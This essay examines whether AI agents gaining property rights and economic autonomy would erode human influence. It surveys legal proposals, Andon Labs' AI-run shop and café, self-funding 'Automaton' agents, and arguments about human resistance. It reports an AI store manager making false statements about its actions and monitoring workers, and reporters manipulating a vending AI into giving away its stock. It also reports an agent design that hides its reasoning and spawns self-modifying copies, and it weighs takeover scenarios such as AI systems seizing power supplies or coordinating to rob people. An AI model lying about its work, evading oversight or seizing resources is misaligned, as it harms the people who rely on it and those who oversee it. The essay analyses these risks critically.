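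| | Designs per hour | Inspections per hour | Designs given up per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| **Person** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The agent is better than the person at both designing and inspecting. But if a design sells for $1, the agent loses $5 in designs for each inspection it does, so it gains by hiring the person to do two inspections an hour for any hourly wage below $10. The person gains from any wage above the $1 an hour they could earn by designing.

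Suppose food, housing and heating cost the person $6 for every hour of work. A wage of $9 would cover that. Now suppose new chips allow many more agents to design lamps, and the price of a design falls to 10 cents. Doing an inspection itself would then cost the agent only 50 cents in lost designs, so it would not pay a person more than $1 an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in inspections, and both sides could still gain from the trade, but the wage is far below the $6 the person needs. In the same way, a horse could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but its work no longer paid for its feed. Cheaper lamp designs do not help the person much if food and housing cost the same as before.

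Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful about wages. If computing power stayed scarce and extremely valuable, AI systems might pay people very well for jobs such as maintaining server racks. The outcome depends largely on which resource is scarce. An AI system short of chips could save them by hiring people, who do not need chips to live. But because people do need energy, a system short of it would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let them starve.

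Salib and Goldstein admit that their scheme will do little good once human comparative advantage runs out. It could weaken well before then, because the employer's gains also shrink as wages fall. In the lamp example, the most that an agent can save by hiring a person falls from $5 to 50 cents per inspection. If each side's gain from a deal in the model also fell by 90%, from 3 to 0.3, the two sides would need 16,667 deals instead of 1,667 before trade was worth more than a successful attack.

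### Assadi's argument that agents would protect everyone's property

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems would avoid taking human property because doing so would make their own property less secure. The argument does not assume that AI systems will want to hire people, who might live entirely on rent and dividends while AI systems did all the work.

Assadi gives the example of Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in property, not counting what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it all, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because owners everywhere would wonder whether their property would be taken next, and many would stop working and investing.

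The main historical example is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned food from peasants. Assadi says in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation cannot explain all of the decline. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from people whose work the country needed, and taking it from people who no longer produced anything might do much less damage.

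The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the problem that AI systems could agree to rob only those who did no useful work, so the systems still working would have nothing to fear. Assadi replied that working systems would expect better ones to replace them one day. They would then be living on their savings, like people, and would not want a rule that let others rob the idle. Even the most capable systems might hold back, because weaker ones could strike or demand higher pay. Filan suggested that the strongest could seize the weaker systems' computers and run copies of themselves instead. Assadi answered that the weaker systems might destroy the computers first, and that small, cheap systems might always be better suited to simple jobs.

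This argument works only if AI systems expect to become obsolete and still own property when they do. Systems that could keep upgrading themselves might never worry about becoming obsolete. Assadi suggested that people might then be able to upgrade themselves too, but Filan pointed out that human brains did not evolve to be easy to upgrade.

Assadi refers to an earlier piece by the economist Robin Hanson, "Prefer Law to Values" (2009). On Hanson's approach, people should worry less about whether machines share their values and more about whether people and machines live under the same law.

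Assadi also thinks that property rights would encourage companies to solve alignment. If an AI system could keep its wages, its developer would earn back the cost of training only if the system wanted to hand them over. Filan objected that a developer who could make a system want to hand over its wages could probably make it want anything, so property rights would add little protection. Assadi expects the first systems to be easy to align, but thinks that the values of later ones may drift. People would then rely on property rights instead of alignment for protection. If Assadi is right, property rights would start to matter at about the time when agents began to keep the wealth they produced.

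### When Assadi's argument fails

A single AI system that was much stronger than everyone else would not need anyone's trust, so it could take everything. Assadi considers this unlikely, but it might happen if AI research sped itself up, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. This would require each doubling of total research effort to more than double the efficiency of AI software. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that this condition has held recently, but expects progress to be harder without new chips and outside data. In early 2026 Assadi put the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent.

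Property would also be insecure if AI systems could coordinate well enough to rob people and trust each other not to rob each other next. Assadi doubts they will coordinate that well, because even perfectly rational parties can hide information or break promises. Two AI systems might jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but either could secretly build in a flaw.

AI systems might also coordinate much better than people, though not perfectly. Assadi notes that Amazon is far better organised than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but does not take the seller's money. But courts and police protect the seller, and Amazon does not run them. The comparison would be much less reassuring in a country where AI systems ran the police.

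The hardest case for Assadi is a rule that protects property only if the owner is an AI system. Assadi points out that most divisions between groups do not lead to war, and thinks alliances might include both people and AI systems. Denying AI systems rights could sharpen the division, as slavery did in Haiti, where the first emperor ordered the killing of all the French in 1804. These are good reasons to doubt that AI systems would unite against people. But if they did, the fear of losing their own property next would not restrain them much, because the rule would protect even agents that had become obsolete.

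The Cherokees' history shows that a society can take property from one group without making everyone else's insecure. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States government and had taken up modern farming, yet Andrew Jackson's administration took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep white settlers off the land, and argues that the policy also hurt Americans because other tribes became less willing to negotiate. That may be true, but the harm to Americans did not protect the Cherokees, and white Americans went on buying and selling land with little fear of losing it in the same way.

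Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly in the stronger side's interest. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off for about 12,000 years, they had lost almost all their technology, and they had no authorities Europeans could negotiate with. Assadi concludes that people would be in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AI systems suddenly confronted them, and safer if many different systems joined human businesses gradually. This seems reasonable, but it means people's safety would depend heavily on how quickly AI developed, which property law does not control.

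### Companies run by AI agents

Courts cannot fine an agent unless they know which agent caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in systems from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems used a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the network.

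One proposal would create a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would name its human owners. AI systems would need a secure digital key to act for the company, and could give other systems narrower permissions. Ines could put her lamp shop into an A-corp, for instance. Its managing agent might let one copy of itself read the accounts and another spend up to $100. If the shop sold a lamp that injured someone, the victim could sue the company without working out which copy had chosen the lamp.

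Arbel and his co-authors expect competition to make these companies behave like single agents with stable goals. An AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so it has a reason to keep the company's key away from systems with other aims. Companies that shared control carelessly would waste their assets and fail. The survivors would have a reason to obey the law, because they could lose assets if they broke it.

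Owners would normally lose only what they had put into the company, though courts could demand more in cases such as fraud. This leaves unsolved the old problem that a company with very little money has very little to lose. Governments would also need to make registration compulsory, because some agents and customers would prefer to stay anonymous.

Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment. They argue that the profits from automation will go to somebody, and as things stand that may well be the few companies that develop AI. Governments could instead tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

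This is a fair answer about wealth, because an A-corp, unlike an unowned agent, has human owners. It is less convincing about control. Elsewhere in the article, Arbel and colleagues say AI systems would behave better because they could build up assets in A-corps and spend them on their own goals. But if Ines can withdraw the profit whenever she likes, her agent has much less to lose by misbehaving. If she cannot, the agent has a stronger reason to obey the law, but her ownership of the business is mainly nominal.

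### Peace without much influence

Rights that prevent a war could also speed up the peaceful loss of human influence. Trade would make agents richer, which would give them a reason to keep the peace, but they could use that wealth to outbid people for land and energy and to decide what the economy produces. Even if agents kept only a small part of new wealth, their share of total wealth could keep growing as long as none of what they kept returned to people.

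The payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's model measure what each side gains, but influence also depends on how the gains compare. Suppose trade is worth 5,001 to people and 500,000 to AI systems. Neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, so peace would be as stable as before. But people would receive only about 1 per cent of the total.

In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. If AI systems would instead win nine times out of ten, they could expect 72 per cent from a war and people could expect 8 per cent. Both sides would then be better off with a deal that left people with 10 per cent. This example also implies that the stronger AI systems became, the less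 they would have to offer people to avoid a war.

Assadi's historical examples also include people who kept property but lost power. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, but Britain held supreme power in India.

Salib and Goldstein consider whether rights might be hard to take back once AI systems were part of everyday life. They expect people would unite to override those rights if AI systems did something terrifying, such as attempting a violent takeover. But a peaceful loss of influence might involve no such event, and by the time people wanted to withdraw the rights, they might depend on the agents for food and electricity.

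Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, the AI company where Assadi is chief of staff, answers that a peaceful loss of this kind can be acceptable. One reason is that people could become much richer even as their share of wealth and power fell. If agents earned their wealth through voluntary trade, they would not have stolen it. Every human generation also leaves the world to successors it cannot control. And if AI systems have interests that matter morally, it may be wrong to stop them from owning anything just to keep humans in charge.

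Barnett's answer seriously challenges the assumption that people must always hold most of the power. But voluntary trade can hurt people who never agreed to it. If a landlord sells a block of flats to an agent that wants the site for a data centre, both may gain while the tenants lose their homes. Not everyone would automatically get richer, either. Someone without shares or land would depend on taxes and public payments, and therefore on a government that might need the agents more than it needed its citizens.

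The comparison with children has limits too. Unlike AI systems, children need clean air and food as their parents do. Most children also grow up caring about at least some of the people who raised them, while it is uncertain whether AI systems would keep caring about people as their values changed.

People who lose power relative to agents can also become worse off in absolute terms, for instance if agents bid up the price of heating faster than people's incomes rise. While people had influence, they could vote for a subsidy or limit how much electricity data centres used. Without it, they would have to rely on agents to keep respecting their property and paying taxes long after the agents had stopped needing human work. Barnett's position is therefore much easier to accept if Assadi is right that agents would protect everyone's property in order to protect their own, but people might find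 out that this was wrong only after losing the power to respond.

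## How much economic autonomy AI agents have now

As of late 2026, an AI agent called Luna manages a shop in San Francisco and another, called Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs, the company behind both, has also given three of the newest AI models bank accounts and told them to start businesses. All of these ventures have lost money. Andon Labs would be entitled to any profit they made.

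Almost everything that agents do with money today is at stage two, where somebody else takes the gain or loss. The disputes about ownership and rights mostly concern stage three, where agents keep their own profit, and stage four, where they also cover their own costs.

### Whether an AI system can own anything

To own property, an AI system would have to be a legal person, able to hold rights and duties in its own name as people and companies do. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system had that status by November 2026. One obstacle, according to both the paper and Harari, is that a court would struggle to punish an AI system. For now, the law attributes whatever an AI system does to a person or a company, and people control companies.

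Four American states have ruled out AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. It applies the same ban to weather, plants and astronomical objects, because AI was almost an afterthought in the early laws. Idaho's law came before ChatGPT, and the debate about it was mostly about animals and the environment. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes the Idaho and Utah statutes as a backlash against campaigns to extend personhood. Tennessee's statute, which became law in April 2026 according to FastDemocracy, deals only with machines. It excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's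 code.

Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills of this kind since 2022. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's analysis shows that Ohio's bill would also stop AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers. That bill was still in committee in April, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*.

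The four laws change very little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. A later legislature could repeal them, and the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court. The laws also do not address whether AI systems may run a company, which is already a legal person.

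### Whether a company can run with no human in charge

How much control an AI system can legally have over a company depends on the type of company. Arbel and colleagues note that the directors of a Delaware corporation must be natural persons, so an AI system cannot sit on the board. The rules for limited liability companies (LLCs) are looser. An LLC has owners, called members, and a private contract, called an operating agreement, that sets out who decides what.

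The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued for years that a person can create a company controlled by software by forming an LLC, writing an operating agreement that makes the company follow the software's decisions, and then withdrawing, which leaves the company with no members. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) examines whether such a company could survive. The model law that many states draw on lets an LLC continue without members for 90 days. One state's statute allows 180 days or whatever other period the operating agreement sets, and a founder could presumably set a very long one.

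Bayern (2019) also suggests a workaround for states that require an LLC to have members. The LLC could have thousands of members and require them to act unanimously, so that in practice they could never change anything. American states generally accept the rules that the state where a company was formed sets for its internal affairs, so he thinks one permissive state would be enough for these companies to operate widely.

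This is a clever reading of the statutes, but a judge might not accept it. If the memberless company owed money to a hundred customers, a court would have good reason to look for whoever set it up. Bayern's argument shows that the law contains a possible route to stage three, but it isn't evidence that any agent has taken it.

Some places have laws for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which make decisions partly through software on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company keeps. UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations body for trade law, examines the statutes of the Marshall Islands, Wyoming and Ras Al Khaimah in the United Arab Emirates. In Wyoming, founders can choose for their company to be "algorithmically managed", and Corporate Direct's *The Wyoming DAO LLC* tells prospective customers that this means AI can manage it. But the manager it describes is a smart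 contract, a program that carries out fixed rules. Choosing a program as manager also does not determine who owns the company.

Delaware is considering a more direct approach, a new legal entity called the artificial intelligence company (AIC). In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) explain that an AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs and could direct it to hold property, take on debts and sue. Both have a stake in the project, since Nay's company leads it and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Each AIC would have one member, a person or an organisation, who would have to keep it adequately funded. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. The pilot would end after 30 months.

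The AIC would therefore have a manager at stage two and a human or corporate owner above it, but it does not exist yet. *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 to ask for documents about the plan. Nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature by November 19, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Argentina's plan for AI-run companies, which might have no human shareholders, would go further if it became law.

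One developer says his agent has already got past these obstacles. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post on a blockchain firm's blog, describes an agent called Manfred that applied for a company tax number on May 1, 2026, opened an insured bank account in the company's name and set up a crypto wallet. The post claims that no human signed the founding documents, and the developer calls the result a "zero-human company". But an ordinary human-owned company can also have a tax number and a bank account. If the developer is the company's member, he can take its money, and Manfred is at stage two, though its owner had less paperwork to do than usual. If the company has no member, it is a test case for Bayern's argument, and no court has yet decided it.

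### Owning money and controlling a wallet

An agent can control money that it cannot legally own. Crypto wallets make this easy. Each wallet has a private key, a long secret number, and the network carries out any transfer signed with that key. It doesn't check whether the signer is the owner, or even human.

Suppose Ines's lamp-selling agent keeps its earnings in her bank account. If she wants to cut off its access, she can prove her identity to the bank and change the password. Now suppose the agent keeps the earnings in a crypto wallet that it created, and holds the only copy of the key. A court may agree that the coins are legally hers, but no bank can reset the key, so the agent still controls them.

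That control is often weaker than it sounds. If the key is stored on a server that Ines rents, she can copy it or switch the server off. Many agents use stablecoins, digital tokens that a company issues and promises to keep at the value of a currency such as the dollar. The company can usually freeze them. An agent with no legal standing also can't sue a supplier who takes its money and sends nothing, so it can safely buy only things that arrive at once or come from sellers it has reason to trust. Computing time is one of these, so a wallet matters more for stage four than for ordinary commerce. A bicycle-lamp business, by contrast, needs warehouses, insurance and credit, which all involve contracts.

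Even if an AI agent "has" $50,000 in a wallet, its economic autonomy depends largely on who else has the key, who pays for the server, and what a court would do if the owner asked for the money.

### How agents pay, and who answers for mistakes

In most agent payments, a person or company gives an agent access to an account and sets limits in advance, and the agent spends within them. *The Coming Era of Autonomous Economies* (Tomar, 2026) describes x402, a protocol built to let agents pay for data and other digital services without a human approving each purchase. India's national payments body is developing a proposal that would let agents prove they have permission to use the country's instant-payment network. A government-led trial of agents in Singapore found that methods for identifying agents, setting their permissions and keeping users in control still needed work.

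These schemes are built for agents that spend on behalf of someone who has authorised them. They are tools for stage two, and better permission systems may well keep agents at that stage.

The volume of payments is harder to establish. Tomar reports secondhand that x402 had processed more than 165 million transactions by April 2026, but this count does not show how much money moved. The total would be $1.65 million if the average payment were one cent, less than many supermarkets take in a month, and $165 million if it were a dollar. The count also does not separate purchases by agents with real tasks from tests or payments between programs with the same owner. Tomar also cites Adobe's finding that visits to American shopping sites from generative AI services rose by 4,700 per cent in the year to July 2025, but a person may have made any purchases that followed.

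Liability for agents' mistakes is still unsettled. If Ines asks for 200 lamps and her agent orders 2,000, the supplier will bill Ines, because the agent has no legal duty to pay. She may blame the company that built the agent, which may reply that she set the spending limit too high. According to Tomar, the International Monetary Fund worries about this kind of legal uncertainty and about whether anyone can trace who authorised a payment. It also worries that many agents might behave alike. If 10,000 shops used the same model and it misread the same supplier's price list, they could all place wrong orders within the hour.

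The most important feature of these rules for human influence is that they hold a person or company responsible for every payment. A shopkeeper who has to pay for an agent's errors has a strong reason to supervise it.

### What happened when agents ran businesses

The best evidence on whether agents could support themselves comes from experiments with real money. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small office shop in an experiment called Project Vend, and the shop lost money. *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated the AI system running a later vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

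#### The shop and the café

Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is a more ambitious test. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and left the rest to Luna, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna chose the stock, set prices, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs' businesses divide this work among several agents, with a lead agent acting as a kind of chief executive and others handling purchasing, customers and deliveries.

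Early sales were poor. The founders told Good Morning America that the rent was around $7,500 a month and that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock but sold only $2,000 worth. Those sales would cover eight days' rent, before counting the cost of the goods. The shop was still losing money in September. The founders say they want to learn how agents fail, and that the shop is not a model for running a business.

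Some of the failures had little to do with retail skill. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Luna made false statements about its actions, monitored its employees and tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan because of system errors. In August Luna moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had by then forgotten the attendance policy it had written and had to be reminded of it.

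Luna, an AI, recommended dismissing a worker, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Headlines nevertheless described the dismissal as an AI firing a human.

An agent's description of its own position is very poor evidence of what it owns. Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market," and said the store's success or failure was on it. Luna does more or less operate the store, but it doesn't own it or bear responsibility for whether it succeeds. It has no lease, no employment contracts and no right to the store's revenue, and Andon Labs has to pay the rent.

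The Stockholm café's sales are directly relevant to stage four. The café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running Mona costs at least as much as the café takes in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. That cost covers only tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge for a model's use. On those days, the café has nothing left over after paying for Mona's tokens, even before it pays for coffee, rent and wages.

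#### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

A shop and a café are awkward tests for AI agents, because the agents need people to carry boxes and pour coffee. Andon Labs' newest experiment, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, avoids this problem by letting agents invent their own online businesses.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. Every business had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, a website, email and the ability to start further agents. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within a day. Each business also had to offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

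All fifteen lost money in the 77 hours of the test. The test was so short that Astra could come first by doing almost nothing. It made no sales, spent only $65 per business on advertising, and refused to accept some websites' terms of service, and its average loss was $89 per business. Among the individual ventures that Andon Labs lists, Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, while Exhibit Volume sold nothing and lost $18.

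The result is better than it sounds, because very few human founders would be in profit three days after opening, particularly if they couldn't contact potential customers. Advertising costs money immediately, but the sales it brings may take weeks. The test shows that the newest models could register a business idea, build a site, take payments and find a few buyers without help, which is most of what stage two requires. It provides no evidence that they can already cover their own costs with what they earn.

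The older experiments suggest that more time alone would not fix this. Luna has been running for months, and some of its mistakes come from forgetting its decisions and losing track of what it has done. But each experiment tests particular models in particular businesses, and the models are improving quickly, so it would be unwise to treat these losses as a lasting safeguard.

### Agents that are meant to pay for their own existence

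Conway Research designed Automaton to reach stage four. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* explains how it works. The program creates its own crypto wallet and gets its own access to online services. It then looks for paid work and spends what it earns on computing, stopping if it runs out of money. If it does well, it can rewrite parts of its own code and start "child" agents, which inherit its rules but develop their own strategies. Conway Research also plans a cloud service where agents could rent servers, run leading AI models and pay in stablecoins without a human opening an account.

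Automaton's three built-in rules forbid harm, require honest work, and let the agent hide its reasoning from strangers. COAI Research, which studies AI safety, doubts that the rules would hold when an agent was about to run out of money. An agent that must earn $3 by midnight or shut down has an incentive to stretch the definition of honest work. The concern is plausible, but COAI bases it on other research on deceptive models, not on anything a running Automaton did. COAI also thinks current versions probably can't cause serious harm.

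The analysis describes working code and an ambition but gives no revenue, running costs or survival times for any agent, so it provides no evidence that an Automaton has ever covered its costs. Mona's token bills suggest that doing so would be hard, although an agent that sold only digital work would avoid the café's other expenses and could use a cheaper model.

Even a published profit might not show that an agent covers its costs. Somebody has to supply its first money, and an agent that runs for a month on $500 from its creator is only spending that gift. People may also send an agent money because they find it amusing or hope to profit from a digital token connected with it. An agent covers its costs only if customers who want its work pay enough for all of its computing, hosting and fees after the starting money has run out. Those costs should be counted at market prices, because free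 computing from the developer is also a subsidy.

Even with money in its wallet, an Automaton may not be independent in practice. Its creator keeps full rights to audit it, and the companies that supply its servers and models can refuse to serve it. But a profitable Automaton would keep running until somebody acted to stop it, whereas Ines's agent stops if she does nothing, because its bills go unpaid.

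### What the job figures can and cannot show

Because people's influence depends partly on employers needing their work, employment figures are relevant too, though they measure influence only indirectly.

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. That would fit research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which Tomar cites. The research suggests that AI can replace work based on written-down knowledge but tends to assist work that depends on experience, so beginners may suffer first.

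The report lists AI only as a possible cause. The size of the gap depends on the trend line, and the years before the pandemic may be a poor guide to those after it. High interest rates or earlier over-hiring could also have discouraged recruitment. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the figure would measure lost jobs, not lost influence. A graduate who can't find office work has clearly lost bargaining power, but she can still vote, and an electrician in a growing trade may have gained bargaining power. The figures also don't show who received the wages that firms saved.

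Tomar's article also includes Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI exposes 300 million jobs worldwide to automation. This is even weaker evidence, because the estimate counts jobs that include tasks AI might do, and a job can lose a third of its tasks and still exist.

People are still heavily involved in the work of AI companies, where AI might be expected to replace them fastest. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

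But the figure doesn't measure how much people's involvement matters. One engineer may redesign a change while another reads it for ten seconds and corrects a name, and both changes count towards the 88 per cent. The other 12 per cent might be spelling fixes or include important decisions. Even if the figure fell to 50 per cent, engineers could keep as much influence if they spent the time they saved on choosing what to build.

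### Where agents stand on the four stages

The table places each case by who has the legal claim to the money and who could end the arrangement.

| Case | Legal claim to the money | Who could stop it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents paying within preset limits | The account holder | The account holder or the payment company | One or two |
| Andon Market and the Stockholm café | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Two |
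| The fifteen online businesses | Andon Labs, which supplied the capital | Andon Labs | Two |
| Delaware's AIC, if it becomes law | The company, and through it a single member | State officials and the courts | Two |
| Manfred's company | The company, whose ownership is unclear | Its bank, the courts and probably its developer | Probably two |
| Automaton | Probably its creator, though the agent may hold the key | Its creator, and the companies that host it | Aims at four |

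Only the crypto cases come close to an agent keeping anything, and even there it would keep the money only until a person with a better claim could recover it.

If Andon Market made a profit next year, Luna would still be at stage two, because Andon Labs could spend the money as it liked. Rising payment volumes would not be evidence of a later stage either, as long as the payments came out of other people's accounts. The first firm evidence of stage three would be a court ordering an owner who had emptied an agent's account to return the money for the agent to use. The first firm evidence of stage four would be an agent that paid its full costs for a year from the fees of unconnected customers and was still running after its creator and its hosting companies had tried to shut it down.

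## Whether people would notice the loss and resist it

AI agents still trade with other people's money, so most of the loss of influence that Kulveit and his co-authors predict would still be to come. People would have time to see it coming, and they could vote, strike or legislate against it. Some critics find the argument for a gradual loss unconvincing because it leaves out this response.

### The objection that politics is missing

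In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences examines the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms build up until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both scenarios count only feedback that increases the danger, as when haulage companies spend their savings from automation on loosening the law. But feedback can also reduce the danger. If 50,000 drivers lost their jobs, their families might vote for a party that promised to tax driverless lorries, and the tax would slow automation.

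Jedlička argues that the gradual scenarios portray people as onlookers while society slides towards catastrophe. He blames technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can choose whether to walk through. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolution, but they assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent it.

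The prospect of resistance is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence smoothly, but a weaker reason to think they would keep it, because people can resist and lose. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. He acknowledges that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. British workers later won the vote and legal protection for their unions, but by then factories and armies depended on them. If that dependence gave workers their leverage, resistance to AI would work best early, while employers and states still need people.

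### How a society might change course

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms, meaning recurring processes through which people's reactions change a technology's effects. One is interpretation, in which people act on what they believe, so even a false belief can have real effects. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, voters who blame AI for redundancies may turn against AI companies even if bad management caused the job losses.

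People with similar beliefs may then organise. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and profits depend on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence. He sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt AI training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on AI. He also notes that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. Turchin argues in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* that popular discontent leads to revolution only when members of the elite break away and organise it. Unemployed lawyers and programmers could provide that leadership.

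Early decisions can also be hard to reverse, which social scientists call path dependence. In 1846 the British Parliament passed the Gauge Act, which settled a contest between rival railway track widths. A law might similarly shape AI for generations, whether it gave people the final say over certain decisions or let agents own companies.

Countries will probably also make different choices. Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of regulation and social security may help it absorb job losses, while China's Communist Party can control how AI is used and what people hear about it. He therefore doubts that the loss of influence would be as global as Kulveit and colleagues expect. China's example shows, though, that a state can restrain AI without giving its citizens more influence.

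The last group of mechanisms is psychological. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds with robots that could not speak within days of meeting them, and the robots comforted the children when their mothers were away. People who grow up with AI companions might defend them. Others might rebel against a system that keeps telling them what to do, out of what psychologists call reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat.

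Most of these mechanisms could either protect human influence or speed up its loss. Jedlička accepts this and presents them as reasons to expect many possible futures, not as a predictive model.

His most original idea is the "social singularity", a break in how society behaves that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. A technological singularity is a point at which AI advances so far that it transforms everything else. For example, a government that believed agents would soon be able to run any company might ban them from owning property and take control of the data centres, years before such agents existed. The government's belief would then have helped to prevent agents from running companies.

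Protests and delays count as a social singularity only if they redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Jedlička also accepts that a government might crush an uprising and emerge stronger, or that people might ignore the warnings. He adds that gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time, much as defenders of the idea describe, before unrest suddenly interrupted it. But an interruption would help only if people still had enough power to change something.

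### Whether slow adoption would leave people in control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a less dramatic reason for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed daily life enormously, but over decades. After researchers invent a method, companies still have to build products with it, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change their habits and rules. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

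Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more and more human work to consist of instructing and supervising AI systems, so people would stay in control even as machines did most tasks. In a follow-up later in 2025, they explained that "normal" did not mean AI's effects would be small or predictable. AI agents have become much more capable since then, but the essay's main argument is about organisations, which change more slowly.

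Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives some support to the idea that the change will be gradual. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) describes AI's effect on work as a "rising tide" that gives workers more time to adapt than a crashing wave would. But the same research suggests that by 2029 AI could complete most of the tasks it studied to a minimally sufficient standard 80 to 95 per cent of the time. That is only three years after the report, and legislatures can easily spend that long on a single complicated law.

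Slow adoption gives people time, but they could still spend that time handing over decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism therefore depends on whether people who supervise AI really control what it does.

### Why people might notice and still carry on

A hospital that lets an agent schedule its operations may treat more patients. If it refuses, its waiting list grows, while any benefit to human influence is spread across the whole country. The managers could understand the argument that people may gradually lose influence and still have a good reason to use the agent.

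People may also find it hard to say when to stop handing decisions to AI. Suppose a ministry makes 400 kinds of decision and hands two of them to AI each month. Each change covers only half a per cent of the kinds of decision it makes, but in less than 17 years it will have handed over all of them. Opponents could object to any particular step, but the minister could truthfully reply that it was no bigger than the last.

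Davidson draws nearly the opposite conclusion from this slowness and thinks that work on gradual disempowerment can mostly wait. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people will understand the problem much better once it begins, and could then use powerful AI to help solve it. With a coup or an AI takeover, by contrast, it may be too late to respond once the danger is obvious.

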